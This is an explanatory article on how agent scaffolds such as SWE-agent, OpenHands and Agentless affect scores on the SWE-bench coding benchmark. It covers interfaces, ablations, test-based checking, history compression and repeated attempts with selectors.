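# Scaffolds and models in software-engineering benchmarks: how much the scaffold adds, and whether the gap is narrowing

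## What is a scaffold, and what does SWE-bench test?

A scaffold is the software around a large language model that lets the model act on a computer. It gives the model its instructions, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results and ends the session. The model and scaffold together make up an agent, a system that can take many steps on a task. Programmers use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to fix bugs and add features. Since 2023, researchers have compared agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) drawn from real bug reports in open-source software. A SWE-bench score depends on both the model and the scaffold, and the same model can score very differently with another scaffold, so it is hard to use the scores to measure the models alone.

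### From text to action

By itself, a language model takes in text and puts out text. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) notes that it therefore cannot edit files, run tests or remember yesterday's session. It can write the command that would run a project's tests, but another program has to execute that command. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window, and a large software project runs to hundreds of thousands of lines.

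The simplest remedy is a loop. *ReAct* (2022), the paper that gave this loop its usual name, described it as widening what a model may do at each step. Let $A$ be the set of actions available in an environment and $L$ the space of language. A ReAct model chooses from $A \cup L$, so it can either act or write down a thought. A thought changes nothing outside the model's own text. When the model chooses an action, the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result as an observation, and the model continues reasoning from there. People now call almost any system that runs this plain loop a ReAct agent.

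A well-known small example is mini-SWE-agent, which the Princeton and Stanford group behind SWE-bench released in July 2025. In PyPI's *mini-swe-agent*, the package's public description, the developers put the agent itself at some 100 lines of Python. It has one tool, the command line known as bash. To follow an action through it, take a bug that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, use as an example. Sphinx is a program that generates documentation from Python code. One of its extensions lays out a section called "Other Parameters" wrongly when the user turns on a certain setting. A run might begin like this:

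1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt, which holds general instructions and the text of the bug report.
2. The model replies with a line or two of reasoning and one command, for instance a search for the function `_parse_other_parameters_section` in the Sphinx code.
3. The scaffold picks the command out of the reply and runs it.
4. The search prints the place where the function stands, around line 684 of a file called `docstring.py`. The scaffold adds the model's reply and this output to the end of the message history.
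5. The scaffold sends the whole history back to the model, which now has the line number in view and can ask to see the code around it.

*Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), a programmer's reading of the source code, describes the same cycle of asking the model, running a command and observing the result. The run ends when the model issues an agreed completion marker or when the run reaches a limit on steps or cost. Each command runs in a fresh process, so changing folders in one command does not affect the next. A failed command does little harm, since its error message goes into the history like any other output.

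A minimal scaffold is a plain loop of this kind, usually with only a command line. To compare models, the maintainers of SWE-bench run each one in mini-SWE-agent, a setting they describe as "just a simple ReAct agent loop". Even a loop this simple involves design choices. Version 1 reads commands from the model's ordinary text, while version 2 has the model request them through a structured interface, and the maintainers warn that results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

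### What else a scaffold may contain

*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) lists four elements a harness must have: a loop, tools, context management, and some control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Without a loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, it cannot touch the project's files. If nothing manages the context, old output builds up until it crowds out relevant information. Without control, nobody can tell whether the agent's account of its work is accurate.

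Mini-SWE-agent has trouble meeting a strict reading of the third condition, because its history only grows. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) still includes it among the eleven coding scaffolds whose source code it compares, as the low end of a range. Treating scaffolds as a range is more useful for benchmarks, because they differ mostly in how far they develop each part.

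Scaffolds differ most visibly in their tools. mini-SWE-agent offers only bash, while Barbaste and colleagues counted 43 tools in Claude Code. Some scaffolds replace general commands with specialized ones. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the tools of SWE-agent, the larger predecessor of mini-SWE-agent: a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, a custom search, and an editor with a built-in linter, which flags likely errors in code.

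Context management determines what the model sees at each step. The scaffold documented in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks the length of the history after every tool result and compresses it once it passes a threshold. Planning means splitting up the task, through a to-do list that the model keeps or sub-agents that each take a piece. A scaffold may check the model's change by running tests on it or having a second component inspect it. Retries range from repeating a command that failed for a temporary reason to producing several complete solutions and choosing one. A simple stopping rule lets the model declare itself finished, within a budget, while a stricter one doesn't let the model finish until a check has passed.

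Scaffolds also differ in who built them. A native scaffold comes from the model's own developer, and an external scaffold comes from anyone else. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) lists Claude Code and Codex as scaffolds from model providers, and Cursor's agent as one from a maker of code editors. The same scaffold can be native to one model and external to another, so Claude Code is native only when used with Anthropic's models. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), developers reportedly train some models for use with a particular scaffold, which is one reason to distinguish native from external scaffolds when comparing scores.

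Many writers say "harness" where others say "scaffold". Some reserve "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before the model starts and "harness" for the program that then runs, but in practice the two overlap. More confusingly, the SWE-bench "harness" is the program that grades finished work, and it gives the model no help.

### A SWE-bench task

On GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, a bug report or feature request is called an "issue" and a proposed change to the code is called a "pull request". Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests (short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should). Then they ran the tests with and without the human programmer's fix and kept only the cases where the fix made at least one failing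 test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

Each task starts from the base commit, the project's code as it stood just before the human fix. The agent gets this code and the text of the issue, and must produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. It does not see the human fix or the tests that came with it. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the project has about 438,000 lines of code, and the human fix changes 33 lines, so much of the work is finding the right place to make the change.

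In the Sphinx task (sphinx-doc__sphinx-8713), the reporter says that "Other Parameters" is badly formatted when the setting `napoleon_use_param` is on, and points to the code they suspect. The human fix makes the function check the setting first and then do what a neighbouring function for ordinary parameters already did. One model that Jimenez and colleagues tried found the correct function but rewrote it as if the setting were always on. Its patch failed a hidden test that generates documentation with the setting off and compares the result with the expected text.

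OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two kinds of hidden tests. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass after the human fix, so they show whether a patch solves the reported problem. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix, so they catch patches that break something else. The median task has one FAIL_TO_PASS test and 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests.

To grade a patch, the evaluation program restores the old code, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. If the patch does not fit the code, the program attempts a small automatic repair, and a patch that still does not fit scores zero. A test that is missing from the results counts as a failure. For task $i$, let $r_i = 1$ if every FAIL_TO_PASS and every PASS_TO_PASS test passes, and $r_i = 0$ otherwise. With $N$ tasks, the resolved rate is

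$$R = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i .$$

There is no partial credit. A patch that cures the bug and breaks one old test earns exactly what an empty patch earns.

These rules do not specify how the patch must be produced. Jimenez and colleagues did not use agents in their first runs. A keyword search picked out files that looked relevant, a program pasted as many as would fit into the prompt, and the model wrote its patch in one pass, without running anything. They deliberately left other methods open, including agents. The benchmark fixes the input and the grading, and leaves everything in between to the scaffold.

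### Versions of the benchmark

The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks. Many early comparisons use Lite, a selection of 300 that is cheaper to run. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released with the benchmark's creators in August 2024, is a subset of 500 tasks that human programmers screened for clear issue texts and fair tests. Most of these are small jobs. Brand and Denain report that the screeners rated 39% of them as under 15 minutes' work for an experienced engineer and another 52% as 15 minutes to an hour.

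*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), from the company Scale AI, introduced a harder set of 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The human-written fixes average 107 lines across four files, and the agent receives a list of requirements in addition to the problem description. Of the tasks, 731 are public, 276 come from the private code of start-up companies, and the remaining 858 are held back to check whether developers have tuned their systems to the public ones. OpenAI has since examined flaws in both Verified and Pro that affect how much a high score means, in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* and *Separating signal from noise*.

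### Reading the scores

Differences between resolved rates are easy to misstate because the rates are percentages. A rise from 40% to 50% is 10 percentage points, or a 25% relative increase. The two measures differ most at low scores, where a rise from 2% to 4% is only two points but doubles the score. The smallest possible difference depends on the number of tasks in the benchmark. One task is worth 0.2 points on Verified and about 0.14 on the public part of Pro.

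In most writing about AI, "base model" means a model that has been trained on large amounts of text but has not yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, instead uses the term for a finished model that runs with a minimal scaffold. In comparisons of scaffolds, a "base model" score is therefore the score of a fully trained chat or reasoning model in a plain ReAct loop, which is itself a simple scaffold.

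The Institute found that agents with the best external scaffolds had stayed ahead of the best base models on SWE-bench, but that the gap had recently begun to narrow. It could not tell why. Newer models may be able to do the work that scaffolds used to do. Scores may also be so close to the highest attainable that real differences no longer show. Or scaffold builders may need months to adapt their work to each new model, so that the newest models are tested without a good scaffold. The reason matters to anyone who judges a model by a test with a minimal scaffold. Such a test comes close to measuring what the model can do if models have absorbed the scaffold's work, but otherwise it underestimates, by an unknown amount, what the same model could do in a better scaffold.

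## How do tools and interfaces raise a model's success rate?

The first models to attempt SWE-bench had no tools, only files found by a keyword search. Of the models that Jimenez and colleagues tested this way, Anthropic's 2023 model Claude 2 did best, resolving 1.96% of the tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 resolved 0.17%. The newer Claude 3 Opus later resolved 3.79% by the same procedure.

### Why the first scores were so low

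Part of the trouble was the search, which used the issue text as the query for BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. With room for 27,000 tokens of code (a token is a word or a piece of one), BM25 found every file that the human fix had changed in about 40% of tasks, and none of them in almost half. To measure the effect of a perfect search, Jimenez and colleagues put exactly the right files into the prompt, a setting they called "oracle" retrieval, and Claude 2's success rate rose to 4.80%. When they also hid everything in those files except the lines that the human fix had touched and 15 lines on either side, the rate rose to 5.93%, so Claude 2 still failed on 94% of tasks when shown almost exactly where to make the change.

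Raising the prompt limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens increased the share of tasks with at least one of the right files in the prompt from 35% to 58%, but it lowered Claude 2's score from 1.96% to 1.22%. Most of the added code had nothing to do with the bug, and the models often could not pick out the faulty lines.

Many patches also failed before any test ran. A patch has to give line numbers and repeat the surrounding lines correctly, and only 43% of Claude 2's patches and 27% of GPT-4 Turbo's could be applied to the code. Rewriting whole files was less successful than writing patches, with Claude 2 scoring 2.2% against 4.8% when the prompt included the right files. Without tools, a model could not check whether its patch applied or whether the program still crashed.

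### An interface built for a model

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these results in *SWE-agent* without changing the model. The same group's SWE-bench website calls SWE-agent the first agent-based system for software engineering tasks. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, credit it with the first empirical evidence that interface design matters when the model stays the same.

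Drawing on research into how people use computers, Yang and colleagues argued that language models are another kind of user and need software that suits them. Human programmers can work in a bare command line, but most prefer an editor that colours the code, flags mistakes and jumps to definitions. Models at the time worked poorly with windows and icons. Every line of output also takes up room in a model's context window and may distract it, whereas a person can skim past irrelevant lines. Yang and colleagues called the set of commands a model may use, together with the form in which the results come back, the agent-computer interface. SWE-agent keeps the plain ReAct loop, with one thought and one command per step, and adds a small set of special commands to the ordinary Linux ones.

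Three of these commands are for searching. `find_file` looks for a file name, `search_file` for a string in one file, and `search_dir` for a string in a whole folder. If a query has more than 50 matches, the command lists none of them and suggests making the query more specific.

The file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, with line numbers, the file's path and a count of the lines above and below. The model moves this window with `scroll_up`, `scroll_down` and `goto`.

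To change code, the model names a range of lines and supplies the replacement, and the viewer then shows the result. Before keeping the change, the `edit` command runs a linter that checks for syntax errors, bad indentation, undefined names and duplicate arguments. If the linter finds one, the command undoes the edit and prints the error, the code as the edit would have left it, and the original code. When Yang and colleagues left the snippet of the failed edit out of this message, the model repeated the same faulty edit more often.

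SWE-agent also trims the history, keeping the last five command outputs in full and replacing each older one with a single line that gives the number of lines removed. The model can still see what it did, without old copies of files it has since changed. When a command prints nothing, such as one that deletes a file, SWE-agent returns a sentence confirming that it ran, because models that received an empty reply often took extra steps to check.

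The prompt contains a demonstration (the record of one successful run on a different task) and a list of tips. One tip is to reproduce the bug before fixing it. The team wrote the tips after reading failed runs on a development set of tasks separate from the test. They then chose the window size, the history setting and the randomness of the model's output by trying combinations on 37 development tasks.

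### One bug in ten commands

The appendix to the SWE-agent paper records a complete run by GPT-4 Turbo on a bug in Requests, a Python library for sending web requests (psf__requests-2317). Each web request names a method, such as GET. The reporter's program supplied the method as raw bytes, which Python writes as `b'GET'`. The library converted this to text so that the letter b and the quotation marks became part of the method's name, and the server answered "404 Not Found". The run went as follows:

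1. `find_file "sessions.py"` returned two paths. The model judged that the copy in the `build` folder was probably generated automatically and chose the other.
2. `open requests/sessions.py` showed the first 100 of the file's 671 lines, which did not include the faulty one.
3. `search_file "builtin_str"` gave two matches, on lines 16 and 428.
4. `goto 428` moved the window to the line `method = builtin_str(method)`.
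5. `edit 428:428` replaced that line with four: a comment, a check for bytes, a line that decodes them, and the old conversion. The linter found no fault, and the viewer showed the new code.
6. `create reproduce_issue.py` opened an empty file.
7. Another `edit` filled it with a script that sends a request with the method `b'GET'`.
8. `python reproduce_issue.py` printed status code 200, which means success.
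9. `rm reproduce_issue.py` deleted the script.
10. `submit` ended the run, and the scaffold collected the changes as a patch.

The patch passed the hidden tests. The model viewed about 200 lines of the file before editing it and never had to write a patch by hand. It ran its script only after the edit, despite the tip, so the successful request alone did not show that the edit had fixed the bug. The human fix is shorter because it calls a function the library already had for this purpose, but the resolved rate counts both fixes equally.

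Across the full benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo's successful runs had a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful runs averaged 21.

### What the loop added and what the interface added

Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite in three settings, with a limit of $4 per task for the agents. The model resolved 2.67% of tasks with retrieved files and a single answer, 11.00% with a loop and an ordinary Linux command line (the "shell-only agent"), and 18.00% with the full SWE-agent interface. Acting in a loop added 8.3 percentage points, and SWE-agent's interface added another 7.0. The loop also accounted for most of the extra cost. A solved task cost $0.13 on average with retrieval, $1.46 with the shell-only agent and $1.67 with SWE-agent.

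The paper's introduction gives a larger gain for the interface, 10.7 points. That figure compares SWE-agent, which had a demonstration in its prompt, with a shell-only agent that had none and scored 7.33%. When both have a demonstration, the gap is 7.0 points, roughly a third smaller than the 10.7 in the introduction. When neither has one, it is about 9.0 points (16.3% against 7.33%). Both gaps were large for the time.

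On all 2,294 tasks, SWE-agent resolved 12.47% with GPT-4 Turbo, then the best published result, and 10.46% with Claude 3 Opus. With retrieval alone, Claude 3 Opus had done better, resolving 3.79% to GPT-4 Turbo's 1.31%, so the scaffold changed which model scored higher. One reason may be that Yang and colleagues developed the interface for GPT-4 Turbo. They did not run Claude 3 Opus as a shell-only agent, so these figures don't show how much of its gain came from the interface and how much from the agent loop.

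### Which parts mattered

To find out what each part contributed, Yang and colleagues ran ablations, which remove or alter one part of a system and leave the rest in place. All the ablations used GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite.

| Change to SWE-agent | Resolved | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | |
| No `edit` command | 10.3% | −7.7 |
| Search that shows matches one at a time | 12.0% | −6.0 |
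| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | −5.3 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% | −3.7 |
| `edit` command without the linter | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| Full history kept | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| No special search commands | 15.7% | −2.3 |
| No demonstration | 16.3% | −1.7 |

The editor mattered most. Without it, the score fell to 10.3%, slightly below the shell-only agent's 11.0%, even though the model still had the viewer, the search commands and the trimmed history. To change a few lines in a plain shell, a model can overwrite the whole file or use `sed`, a text-replacement command that is awkward for multi-line changes. Neither prints the result, so a mistake can go unnoticed until something else breaks.

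The linter accounts for 3.0 of those points. It catches an error at the step where the model makes it, when the cause is still obvious. In 51.7% of the runs on the full benchmark, the linter rejected at least one edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one rejection the chance fell to 57.2%. Some of that drop must be because the rejected edits were harder to begin with. One drawback of the linter is that it forces some changes into a particular order. For example, a model cannot remove a parameter from a function's header while the body still uses the name, since the linter would report an undefined name.

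Showing search matches one at a time, as many human editors do, was worse than offering no special search at all (12.0% against 15.7%). The model tended to step through every match, which used up its budget and filled its context window. The best version printed the list of matches only if it was short. In the file viewer, showing 100 lines worked better than showing 30 lines or the whole file. These results agree with the earlier finding that Claude 2 did worse when its prompt held more retrieved code. SWE-agent was also better than BM25 retrieval with Claude 3 Opus at reaching the right files, scoring 59% against 45% on a measure that rewards changing the right files and penalizes changing wrong ones.

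Feedback from running code probably explains another part of the gain, though the ablations did not isolate its effect. On HumanEvalFix, a set of short debugging problems, SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo fixed 87.7% of the Python problems, while GPT-4 without an agent had scored 47.0%. The comparison is loose because the GPT-4 versions differ, but navigation can hardly explain the gap, since these problems have no large project to search.

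A special interface can also introduce its own faults. In a run on Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the model searched for the text `--notes`. The `search_dir` command passed the text to the search program `grep`, which treated it as an option and printed an error. The model said it would fix the quotation marks, but it sent the same command again and got the same error. It solved the task after searching for `notes` instead.

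### What the ablations cannot show

Adding up the losses in the table overstates the value of the interface. Removing the editor lowered the score by 7.7 points, removing the search commands by 2.3, showing whole files by 5.3, and keeping the full history by 3.0. These losses total 18.3 points, more than SWE-agent's entire score and far more than its 7.0-point lead over the shell-only agent. The parts depend on one another; the `edit` command, for instance, needs the line numbers that the viewer prints. Yang and colleagues had also tuned the parts together, so removing one may hurt the score more than adding it to a bare shell would help.

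Chance is a smaller problem, at least for the big effects. Six runs of the unchanged system scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, and a loss of 7.7 points, or 23 tasks, is much larger than that variation. The 1.7-point loss without the demonstration is only five tasks and is much less certain.

All the ablations used one model, and the development runs hint that other models would have responded differently. Doubling the window to 200 lines lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score on the 37 development tasks from 15.1% to 10.8%, but Claude 3 Opus's only from 8.1% to 7.1%. An interface that makes up for a particular model's weaknesses may be worth less to a model without them. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) calls such interfaces "transitional mechanisms" and proposes redesigning software so that agents can call it directly. Guo and colleagues note that developers increasingly train tool use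 and error recovery into the models themselves. The SWE-bench group's own mini-SWE-agent later dropped the special commands and kept only bash.

A better interface would not have prevented some failures. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 248 failed runs by cause, after finding that its labels matched their own on 87% of a 15-run sample. In 52.0% of the failures, the model wrote a fix that was wrong or too narrow. In another 23.4%, its edits repeatedly failed. Better tools could reduce the failed edits, but avoiding a wrong fix in the right place requires a better model or some way of checking and choosing between fixes.

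### OpenHands, a more general design

*OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a general-purpose scaffold, first released as OpenDevin, for web browsing and office-type tasks as well as programming. Its actions are mostly code. At each step the model can run a bash command, execute Python in a session that stays open, or control a web browser. An event stream records every action and its result in order, and the scaffold builds the model's next prompt from it. The main agent can hand a job such as web browsing to a specialized agent. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) contrasts this with SWE-agent, which uses a single agent built specifically for software engineering.

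Wang and colleagues add a ready-made function to OpenHands only when a model cannot easily write the code itself, or when the job needs another model, such as one that transcribes speech. They included file editing under this rule, and took the editing and scrolling functions from SWE-agent and Aider, an open-source coding assistant. The OpenHands and SWE-agent teams had different aims, but both decided that the models of 2024 needed help with editing. This is consistent with SWE-agent's ablations, in which the largest loss involved editing.

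On SWE-bench Lite, OpenHands resolved 22.0% of tasks with GPT-4o and 26.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SWE-agent resolved 18.0%, but it used the older GPT-4 Turbo, so these scores do not show which scaffold was better. Agentless, which replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence of steps, resolved 27.3% with GPT-4o, about five points more than OpenHands with the same model.

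## What do task decomposition, checking and repeated attempts add?

Agentless scored higher than OpenHands with the same model, even though it never lets the model choose its next step. Xia, Deng and colleagues (*Agentless*, 2024) argued that open-ended loops were too difficult for the models of the time. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns on one bug, had to use its tools correctly in each, and could be misled for the rest of the run by one mistake. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each turn, a run of 30 turns fails with probability $1-0.99^{30}$, or about 26%. Xia and colleagues therefore fixed the order of the steps in the program and used the model only to carry out each step.

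### A fixed order of work

Agentless looks for the faulty place, proposes repairs and then filters them by running tests:

1. The scaffold prints the project's folders and file names as a tree, and the model names the files that most likely need a change. A separate search compares the meaning of the issue text with pieces of the code. The scaffold combines both results and keeps three files.
2. For these files, the scaffold shows only the headers of the classes and functions, and the model picks the ones to read in full.
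3. The model reads them and names the places to edit. The scaffold repeats this step to get four sets of places.
4. For each set, the model writes ten patches, which makes 40 candidates. A patch consists of a snippet to find and a snippet to put in its place.
5. The model writes 40 versions of a small program that should reproduce the bug. The scaffold runs them on the old code, discards those that do not show the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest as its reproduction test.
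6. The scaffold runs the project's existing tests on the candidates and keeps the patches that break the fewest. Of these, it keeps the ones that pass the reproduction test, and submits the patch that occurs most often.

With GPT-4o, Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite (32.00%) at an average cost of $0.70. The 27.3% in the OpenHands comparison came from an earlier version, and the later published paper, *Demystifying LLM based Software Engineering Agents*, gives 98 fixes. SWE-agent with the same model resolved 18.33% at $2.53 and used more than six times as many tokens. Eight commercial systems scored higher than Agentless, but no open-source system did. The best commercial system, CodeStory Aide, reached 43.00% using both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, Agentless resolved 38.80%, the highest score of any system that used GPT-4o, and OpenAI chose it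 to present the coding results of GPT-4o and o1.

The weakness of a fixed order is that the scaffold cannot return to its search, so a task that goes wrong there usually stays wrong. The three files selected included the right ones in 81.67% of tasks, but any one set of edit locations included all the right ones in only about half. Xia and colleagues found that commercial agents did better than Agentless on issues that gave no clue to the location, where free searching helps most.

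Model developers still use the Agentless design. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training a family of reasoning models, keeps the phases but simplifies the search for the faulty code so that the model can spend more of its reasoning on the repair.

### Planning and division among roles

A scaffold can also divide a task among several copies of a model with different instructions. In *MASAI*, each sub-agent has its own objective and strategy, and its history stays short because it handles only one part of the job. The system resolved 28.33% of SWE-bench Lite, somewhat less than Agentless, at under $2 per issue.

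Triframe, a scaffold from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, divides up each decision instead. An advisor first suggests a strategy, several actors propose commands in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold then runs the highest-rated command, whereas a ReAct loop runs the one command that the model proposes. One version uses six proposals, three that follow the advisor's plan and three that ignore it, to make the ideas more varied. Each proposal's rating is the average of two scores between −2 and 2. The same model plays every role.

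Triframe guards against a single bad command, but for each command that runs, the model has to write a plan, six proposals and the ratings. Whether this improves results seems to depend on the model, since in METR's preliminary measurements GPT-5 did better with Triframe and Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a controlled test of planning and rating outside software engineering, on general-assistant questions that involve web browsing and reading files. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds: a plain ReAct loop, a scaffold with a planner that splits up the task, an actor that does the parts and a rater that reviews progress, and a scaffold that made the model write a complete plan before using any tools. On the harder questions, ReAct was the worst scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7, 28 points behind the best after Starace excluded runs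 spoiled by a software fault. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds for GPT-5.5 was 6 points. The scaffold with a planner, actor and rater beat ReAct on these questions only with Anthropic's models.

Planning alone may not account for the 28 points. The ReAct loop had a web browser, while the other scaffolds had a search tool. Starace also ran all the models without their built-in reasoning, so a written plan may have helped more than it otherwise would.

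### Checking and recovery

Xia and colleagues measured how much tests help Agentless choose among its 40 patches per task by adding one kind of test at a time. Submitting the most common patch without any testing fixed 77 of the 300 tasks. Filtering by the project's existing tests raised this to 81, and adding reproduction tests raised it to 96. The reproduction tests cost about $0.25 per task, over a third of the total cost.

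These tests were often wrong. The model wrote a test that showed the bug in the old code for 213 tasks, but only 94 of those tests passed when Xia and colleagues applied the human fix. The other 119 would have rejected a correct solution. To limit the harm from wrong tests, the scaffold applied the existing tests first and ignored the reproduction test if no patch passed it.

In an open-ended loop, a wrong test can do more harm, since the model may keep changing correct code until the test passes. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes this risk in its study of runs on Verified. Several strong models in the study often wrote tests in mini-SWE-agent, so some checking now happens even in a scaffold that has no separate step for it.

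A dedicated checking step can still add to this. The scaffold in *SWE-Doctor* (2026) uses several reproduction tests to diagnose a bug while the program runs. Averaged over several models, it resolved 75.7% of SWE-bench Verified, 2.0 points more than mini-SWE-agent. On SWE-bench Pro, it gained 8.0 to 8.9 points over the two scaffolds it was compared with, which suggests that checking helps more on harder tasks. Such gains count only if the agent writes the tests itself. *TDFlow* (2025) gives its workflow the human-written tests that SWE-bench normally hides, which makes the task easier.

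When a check finds a mistake, the scaffold can retry the step or roll back to an earlier state. METR, for example, added retries for model requests that time out. SWE-agent's linter rolls back one edit at a time, and Guo and colleagues count saved checkpoints of the whole run among the functions of newer scaffolds. In the 30-turn example, a scaffold that catches and undoes half of the fatal mistakes would cut the failure rate from 26% to about 14%. In Starace's experiment, the two scaffolds with a planning step recovered from errors more often than the plain loop on the harder questions, and with fewer tool calls.

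### Compressing a long history

In a plain loop, the history grows with every step, so each step costs more than the last, and a long run may not fit in the context window. A scaffold can drop old command outputs, as SWE-agent does, or have a model summarise them, as OpenHands and the code editor Cursor do. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in SWE-agent on Verified, using five model configurations. Dropping old outputs cost half as much as keeping the full history and resolved as many tasks as summarising did, sometimes slightly more.

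Compression does not usually raise the score by itself. In *CliffCompaction* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 resolved 73.87% of Verified with its full history and 73.27% when the scaffold compressed the history at 32,000 tokens, a difference of about three tasks in 500. METR tried a simple scaffold with automatic compression on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In preliminary results, it did worse than METR's main scaffold, which had been through many more rounds of improvement.

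The effect of compression also depends on its timing. In *AutoCompact* (2026), compression at a fixed length lowered the pass rate on Verified by 1.6%, while a model that chose when to compress raised it by 9.2%. Some of that gain comes from extra training in when and how to compress, but SelfCompact, which only guides the model during the run, without extra training, also scored higher than keeping the full history. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) found a gain of 12 points on long Verified sessions, for an agent whose context window was small for the amount of reasoning it did. Compression therefore seems to raise scores mainly when a run would otherwise exceed the window, and to save money the rest of the time.

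### Several attempts and a selector

A scaffold can also run the whole task several times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p=0.4$ and five attempts, this is about 0.92.

But SWE-bench grades only one patch per task, so the scaffold needs a selector to choose which to submit. If it picks one of the five at random, the score stays at 0.4. If it picks a correct patch in 80% of the cases where one exists, the score is $0.92 \times 0.8$, or about 0.74.

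Real attempts are not independent, because the same model faces the same task each time. Imagine that a model solves half of the tasks with probability 0.8 and never solves the other half. A single attempt still succeeds 40% of the time on average, but five attempts include a correct patch on just under 50% of the tasks instead of 92%. In general, let $q(x)$ be the probability that one attempt solves task $x$. The average share of tasks with at least one correct patch among $k$ attempts is

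$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-q(x))^k\right],$$

which is never higher than the result for independent attempts with the same average. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, call the tasks with $q(x)=0$ blind spots. More attempts cannot solve them, however good the selector.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, eight times on each Verified task in mini-SWE-agent. To choose among the resulting patches, a model first rejected those that looked wrong, then compared the rest in pairs. The patch that won the most comparisons became the answer.

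| GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-bench Verified | Resolved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 67.0% |
| Eight attempts, with the selector | 76.4% |
| Eight attempts, with perfect choice | 79.0% |
| Sixteen attempts, with perfect choice | 79.2% |
| Eight independent attempts, with perfect choice (calculated) | 99.99% |

The selector gained 9.4 of the 12.0 points that a perfect selector would have gained. For 105 of the 118 tasks that the system still failed, none of the eight patches was correct. Sixteen attempts raised the upper limit by only 0.2 points, so further attempts with this model would add almost nothing.

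In theory, even a weak judge can select well if it votes enough times. If it prefers the correct patch of two with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}+\sigma$, the majority of $r$ independent votes is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2r\sigma^2}$. In the experiment, going from one to three votes per pair improved the score only from 75.48% to 76.16%, perhaps because a judge tends to repeat its own errors. Giving the judge more information can also help. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues let it inspect the project's code, the score of another model, Qwen3.6-27B, rose from 67.0% to 69.6% with the same set of patches.

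Other selectors choose a patch by agreement. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) makes four attempts and submits the patch that agrees most with the others. It measures agreement by how the model processes each patch internally, not by the patch's wording. This method fails when the model repeats the same mistake. Agentless generated 40 candidates per task and had a correct one for 126 tasks, but it submitted a correct patch for only 96. Xia and colleagues found that later samples rarely changed the result because they could not outvote the most common patch.

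The figure for perfect choice is an upper limit that no real system can be expected to reach. METR gave an extreme example, a hypothetical "composite" agent that takes the best result on each task from all the agents METR had tested. It would succeed half the time on tasks that take humans about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR called this result strongly biased upward because the composite is built by picking the luckiest agent on each task after the results are known.

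The full SWE-bench leaderboard lists systems that make several attempts alongside simple loops, and SWE-bench's maintainers describe some entries as "multi-rollout and review type systems". *TDFlow* describes one system as the best on Verified at the time among those that do not see the hidden tests. In that system, several instances of an agent each propose a patch, and a selection module filters them. The score of such a system is measured after selection, so it does not show how much the repetition added unless the score of a single attempt by the same agent is also reported.

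### Better organisation or more computation?

Eight attempts use about eight times as much computation as one, before counting the judging. GPT-5.4 nano's 9.4-point gain came from that extra computation, since each attempt ran in the same minimal scaffold. With one vote per pair, the whole system cost $0.97 per task. Sunkaraneni and colleagues compare this with a published result for Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model, which scored 76.4% at $1.05. The two costs come from different settings, but they suggest that a small model with more computation can match a stronger model at a similar price.

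Agentless shows a gain from organisation, because it beat SWE-agent with the same model at less than a third of the cost. Some of its score comes from repeated attempts. It fixed 96 tasks with 40 patches per task, and 80 with four, one for each set of edit locations. But 80 is still well above the 55 that SWE-agent fixed with GPT-4o.

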